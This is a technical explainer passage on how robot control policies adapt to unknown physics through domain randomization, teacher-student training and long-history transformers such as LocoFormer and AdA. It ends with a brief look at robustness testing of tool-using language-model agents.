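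$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,R\;\middle|\;R\le Q_\epsilon(\theta)\,\right]$$

Here $R$ is the return of an episode in a randomly drawn world, and $Q_\epsilon$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes do not exceed. Setting $\epsilon=1$ gives ordinary domain randomization, while $\epsilon=0.1$ counts only the worst tenth of episodes.

In each round of training, the algorithm draws 240 worlds and runs one episode in each. Rajeswaran and colleagues updated the policy on all the episodes for the first 100 rounds, then on only the 24 with the lowest returns for the next 100. Using only the worst episodes from the start made learning unstable, because the policy saw too few good episodes to learn from. An episode can also go badly because of an unlucky start, so a low return doesn't always indicate difficult physics.

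They tested memoryless policies on a simulated hopper whose mass, friction, damping and inertia varied:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Random worlds, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Random worlds, worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |

Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean and the median by about 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. A cautious policy would be expected to do slightly worse in good conditions and much better in bad ones. Ordinary randomization wasn't especially cautious here, as its low 10th percentile shows. It also beat training in a single world at every level in the table.

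In a separate test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied only the mass of the hopper's body. Their policy performed almost as well at every mass as policies trained for a single mass. A single strategy can therefore come close to specialized policies when the best movements are similar under different physics, and in that case estimating the physics would improve performance little.

### Why a student may never learn to test

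An oracle already knows the physics, so it has no need to test it. A student trained to copy the oracle therefore sees no examples of test actions, even when a test would improve its overall performance. The comparisons above can hide this limitation. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the general problem that demonstrations lack the exploration an imitator needs when the demonstrator knows more than the imitator.

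If the student copies the teacher's choices as well as it can, the probability that it takes action $a$ after observing history $h$ is

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s,\xi)\;\middle|\;h\,\right]$$

The student averages what the teacher would do in all the worlds $\xi$ that are still possible. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with an agent on a line of squares with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only nearby squares, so it steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If it starts 9 steps from seeing either end, this takes 81 steps on average. Walking steadily in either direction would bring an end into view in 9 steps, and the student could turn round if the goal wasn't there.

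Copying the oracle can even be worse than hedging. In the version of the invented pushing task where a wrong push ends the episode and a safe tap reveals the surface, a student that copies the oracle has to choose at random between a light and a firm push on the first step, and earns 5 points on average. Hedging with medium pushes throughout earns 6, and tapping first earns 9. A three-way comparison using this student would make the oracle's entire 4-point lead over the hedger look unavoidable, even though a policy that tapped first would recover 3 of those points.

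*RAIL* (2026) shows that the student can match the teacher exactly if, given the student's observations, the teacher's extra information makes no difference to its action. A robot with a fixed payload may nearly meet this condition after a few steps, once its recent movements have revealed the weight. The condition is most likely to fail at the start of an episode, or whenever ordinary behaviour reveals too little.

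RMA's student copies the teacher's code rather than its actions, but the same limitation applies. The student learns by minimizing squared error, so when the history contains little information about the physics, it tends to output an average code. The policy acts as if that code were correct, because it trained only with true codes. This form of certainty equivalence works well when walking reveals the physics within half a second, but it gives the robot no reason to test the ground by sliding a foot forward before putting weight on it. Training the student on walks guided by its own predictions doesn't solve the problem, because the walking policy still hasn't learned that an action can improve the next prediction.

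Iannotta and colleagues' training procedure also gives a policy little reason to test the physics. During training, the estimator uses stored experience from the same simulated world, which can include earlier episodes. The policy may therefore receive a good estimate before it has touched the box. On the real robot, the estimate depends entirely on what the policy has done in the current episode.

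One remedy is to change the teacher. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a simulated maze in which the teacher sees all eight surrounding squares and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher's fastest route involves no turning, but the student has to turn often to avoid obstacles it can't see. The teacher therefore has to make turns it doesn't need so that the student can copy them. Another remedy is to train a policy with memory directly on reward, as Peng and colleagues did, so that a test action can increase the total reward by leading to better actions later.

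## Controllers with long histories

A policy trained directly on reward can learn to run tests, but only if its history still contains the result when the result becomes useful. Walking controllers such as Rapid Motor Adaptation keep about half a second of history. That is long enough to register a slip, but by the time someone stands a fallen robot back up, the controller has no record of the fall. Since 2023, researchers have trained policies that keep many seconds of history, in some cases across several attempts at the same task.

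### How a transformer uses its history

Most of these policies are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) used a small transformer with 1.4 million weights to control Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid robot. At each step the network receives the robot's recent sensor readings and actions, and it outputs the next action.

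The network turns each past step into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like a label, and the value is the information stored under it. The current step produces a third list, the query. The network compares the query $q$ with each key $k_i$, then takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

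Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key. If three past steps have scores $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so most of the output comes from the first. This operation is called attention. Training adjusts how the network computes queries, keys and values, so the network can learn, for example, to give a high weight to the moment when a joint failed to follow a command. A recurrent network has to combine every new observation with its earlier ones in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a separate entry for each step until that step drops out of its window.

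The controller for the humanoid robot Digit used a history of 16 steps, or about a third of a second. It was trained in randomized simulations, and Digit then walked outdoors for a week of full-day tests without falling. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2024) describes a follow-up in which Digit covered more than four miles of hiking trails.

Radosavovic and colleagues also report signs of adaptation. Digit took small steps down a ramp and returned to its normal gait on flat ground. When it caught a foot on a step, an obstacle it had never met in training, it lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts. Versions of the controller with longer history windows did better on simulated slopes. But the controller can detect a ramp from the tilt of the body without any history. A collision drops out of its window after a third of a second, so later attempts to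 clear the step must have depended on traces of the collision that remained in the robot's posture and motion.

### Remembering earlier attempts

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) trained an agent, AdA, that kept its memory from one attempt to the next. AdA moved around simulated 3D rooms whose rules were partly hidden. For instance, bringing two objects together might make both disappear and a third appear, and AdA had to find out which combination produced the object it needed.

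Each attempt, or trial, lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the room returned to its starting state. The agent kept its memory across all the trials of a task and lost it before the next task. Training tasks had one to six trials. Reward from every trial counted, so a failed experiment in the first could increase the total by helping the agent avoid the same mistake in the second. RL² had used this arrangement on simpler tasks.

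On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks, the agent scored higher in its last trial when it had more trials. In one task, it first tried various combinations of objects and sometimes reached a dead end. With more trials, it collected the right objects and combined them more efficiently. The early combinations look like attempts to test the rules, although an agent can also discover a rule by accident while pursuing its goal.

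The room resets after each trial and only the agent's memory carries over, so a hedging agent would score about the same every time. The Adaptive Agents Team also trained an agent on single trials only. It did no better than AdA on a first trial, so learning to improve over later trials had not made AdA worse at the first.

### LocoFormer

In *LocoFormer* (September 2025), Liu, Pathak and Agarwal applied learning across trials to walking robots. They generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, proportions, masses and motor settings far more widely than usual. None was a copy of a commercial robot. The policy received no description of its body, so it had to infer from experience what kind of robot it was controlling.

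In each training episode, the policy had a randomly chosen amount of practice time, followed by one final trial. During practice, it could fall and restart as often as necessary. It kept its memory throughout the episode, and the training objective summed the reward from every trial.

Comparing every step with every other takes a lot of computation when a controller acts 50 times a second. LocoFormer therefore divides its history into segments and stores the results of earlier calculations. Each layer of the network can draw on the previous segment, so each layer extends the usable history by one segment. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, the limit is 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. On a robot, the network has direct access to only the last 5 seconds, and older information can reach it only through the stored results.

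Liu and colleagues tested the policy on simulated versions of ten real robots that it had not trained on, using 1,000 randomized environments per robot. They scored it from 0 to 1 by its average progress towards a random goal.

| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | H1 (humanoid) | Spot (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
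| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transformer with a 64-step history, told the body's structure | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The policy with the shorter history, which could remember 1.3 seconds, did almost as well as LocoFormer on several robots but failed almost completely on TRON1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history length, because the policy also received a description of the body, which may have misled it on an unusual robot. The recurrent network was trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer and could in principle remember for longer than a second, so it probably scored low because it was hard to train. Neither comparison shows how LocoFormer would have done with a short history.

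In another test, the researchers doubled the randomization ranges and put newly generated robots on rough ground. They measured how long each robot stayed up in a six-second trial, running 50,000 episodes for each amount of practice. All four types of robot stayed up longer after more practice. LocoFormer kept improving over several seconds, whereas earlier types of controller stopped improving after a few tenths of a second.

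### Trials on damaged robots

The real-robot trials show larger changes in behaviour. Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again within two or three seconds. A rolling robot began to walk when they disabled its wheels and went back to rolling when they restored them. When they disabled a Go2's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move forward.

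The delay in the last case is evidence of long memory, because a memoryless policy would probably have stayed stuck, as OpenAI's did with the block. Locked wheels are weaker evidence, since a policy can detect that a wheel isn't responding in a fraction of a second.

The clearest example of learning from a fall came from a robot balancing on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell in the first trial but was walking steadily by the third, and it stayed up when the researchers pushed it or added weight.

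### Is the improvement due to memory?

Liu and colleagues don't report a version of the two-legged trial in which they cleared the controller's memory after each fall, so a better third trial could be due to a luckier start.

The simulations come closer to such a control. With no practice, LocoFormer starts the scored trial with an empty memory. After five seconds of practice, it starts from a fresh position but keeps its memory of the practice. The same network controls the same kinds of robot in both cases. TRON1's improvement from 0.87 to 0.96 over 1,000 environments is much too large to be chance, so the stored history must have helped.

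The history may have helped because the policy learned about TRON1's body from it, or simply because the policy works better with a full memory than with an empty one, whatever the memory contains. Giving the policy five seconds of history from a different robot would separate these explanations. If the policy had learned about TRON1's body, another robot's history should help less or even do harm.

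For most of the other robots, LocoFormer did almost as well as the specialists without practice, so practice could hardly raise its score. Much of its adaptation may take place in the first seconds of a trial. Consistent with this, the network's internal activity was similar for four humanoids during the first second and clearly different for each by five seconds. As with the probes of the cube policy, this doesn't show that the policy used the information.

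### Controls in later work on manipulation

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, added a memory of past observations, actions and rewards to vision-language-action models. They trained the memory on records of a robot improving at a task, arranged from early attempts to late ones. In simulation, success rates rose from one episode to the next. When the researchers removed the history by setting the memory to zero, success stayed near zero. When they supplied the first episode's history repeatedly, success rose once and then levelled off.

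Setting the memory to zero seems to have done more than remove past experience. In a related test on the same two tasks, the policy succeeded about 55% and 65% of the time before it had any earlier episodes to learn from. The near-zero success rate with the memory set to zero therefore suggests that the change broke the policy, perhaps by also erasing information it needed within the current episode.

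A model could also improve with every episode without learning anything from them. Later attempts in the training records are better, so the model could learn to imitate poor attempts when its history is short and good ones when it is long. The repeated first episode doesn't rule this out, since it always looks like the beginning of a record.

In one task, a real robot had to put a power adapter on one of two plates, and only the reward afterwards showed whether it had chosen correctly. Averaged over 44 runs, success rose after the first episode. The policy couldn't have found the right plate by counting episodes, so it must have used the earlier reward. The same team's fruit-moving results are less certain. The robot succeeded in 19 of 45 first episodes and 28 of 45 fourth episodes, but the original model without the added memory succeeded in 21 of 45, and the difference between 21 and 28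 could be chance.

*Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that resemble the invented pushing example. In one, a real robot had to slide an object to a stop between two lines. The right speed was 1.4 metres per second on a slippery surface and 2.2 on a rough one. The robot had three attempts, and the last two had to succeed. A policy without history used 1.8 metres per second every time and failed in 95% of episodes.

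A speed of 1.8 was wrong for both surfaces, although choosing it looks like hedging. The policy had learned by imitation, and a middle speed keeps the average error small when the demonstrations contain both a low speed and a high one. A memoryless policy trained on reward should have picked one of the two correct speeds and succeeded about half the time. In another task, flinging a simulated cloth of unknown mass, a middle speed did work as a hedge. It succeeded 54% of the time, with cloths of medium mass, and failed with very light and very heavy ones.

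Gao and colleagues' own policy learned to correct its speed. In simulated pushing, its fourth attempt drew mainly on the second, which had gone too far, and the third, which had fallen short. The program that produced the demonstrations had access to the true friction but started at a middle speed and gradually narrowed in on the right one, so the policy had examples of searching to copy. This is a practical way around teachers that never test, but it means the search came from the demonstrations and not from randomization alone.

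*MEM* (2026) also taught adaptation by example. When its robot failed to pick up a chopstick, for instance, a person demonstrated a better grasp height. Trained on such corrections, a model with memory changed its approach after a failure much more effectively than one without.

### When a short history is enough

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, found that 0.4 seconds of history was enough to detect a restricted joint or an added load on a Go2. Longer histories improved the estimates up to about one second. Beyond that, they helped little or made the estimates worse. A walking policy that received these estimates did much better in simulation than one trained to use the history directly. On the real robot, the policy that received the estimates kept walking with a locked leg and with a 5 kg load.

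This is consistent with LocoFormer's results. The Go2's controller only had to estimate a few properties of a known robot, all of which affect every stride. LocoFormer has to identify a whole body, and a trial in which the robot falls immediately provides little evidence.

A policy that sees a short history can still be cautious. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a policy trained with Rapid Motor Adaptation as still conservative when the randomization range was wide, in simulated tests of a two-legged robot carrying 15 kg.

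More history can reduce performance. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared policies given one step of history with policies given nine. With nine steps, success at inserting a plug fell from 19 of 20 attempts to 12 of 20, while success at sorting objects by weight rose from 18 of 30 to 48 of 49. Sorting improved because the longer window included the moment of lifting, when a heavy object makes the arm lag behind its commands.

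The failures probably come from a shortcut in imitation learning. In a smooth demonstration, the last few commands predict the next one well, so the policy learns to continue its own movement and responds too little to the plug. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in a model that always received its most recent actions. Its developers instead gave the model randomly chosen parts of the episode during training. Gao and colleagues found that simply giving policies long histories reduced success on standard tasks that need no memory, so they added a switch that lets the policy ignore its history. During simulated pushing, the switch was off 58% of the time.

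In *VIRAL* (2025), humanoid policies with a history did better than one that used a single step, and longer histories helped more. The useful length depends on when the evidence appears and how long the policy needs to keep it.

### Language-model agents with unreliable tools

Researchers have begun to apply domain randomization to language models that call software tools, such as a search service or a database. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. They added typing errors to requests, added duplicate tools, gave tools misleading names and descriptions, and made a model's first tool call return an error such as a timeout. They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on examples with the first three groups of disturbance. Its accuracy on disturbed tasks was 46.3%, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained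 on clean examples, and the two did about equally well on clean tasks. Neither had trained on tool-call errors, which lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points for the model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 for the randomized model.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this last improvement to more persistent retrying. Among the failed cases, the share in which the model gave up without another call fell from 47% to 34%. A fixed habit of calling again after any error would produce this result, so the test can't distinguish tolerance of faults from adjustment to them. Each task has only one error, always on the first call, and the score depends on the next response. Showing adjustment would require a longer task in which one tool stays broken while another recovers, so the agent has to learn which one to stop using.

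### Training variety and model size

A long window isn't enough for a policy to learn across trials. The Adaptive Agents Team found that a recurrent network of the same total size as AdA failed to adapt in their tasks, though adding attention closed most of the gap. Recurrent memory was enough for the cube policy to recover from changes in its physics, but that policy only had to handle one object with one hand.

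Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised AdA's scores on new tasks, and the larger of two models gained more. AdA failed a task, solvable by people, that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

Larger models did better too. The team compared transformers with 6 million to 265 million weights, not counting the other parts of the agent. Size helped more when the agent had many trials than when it had one, so the larger models were also better at using experience. A longer memory had the same effect. Scores over five trials kept rising as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though the five trials lasted at most 1,500 steps in total. The agent apparently made better use of steps it could look up directly than of information passed along through the layers. LocoFormer's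 18-second limit is also theoretical, so its useful memory may be shorter.

Liu and colleagues credit LocoFormer's adaptation to both its training on varied robots and its long history, but they didn't vary the two separately. Training it took about 500 times as much computing as training a specialist for one robot. They also compared versions with different numbers of layers, but each extra layer in LocoFormer both enlarges the network and extends its memory by another segment, so those comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of a longer history.
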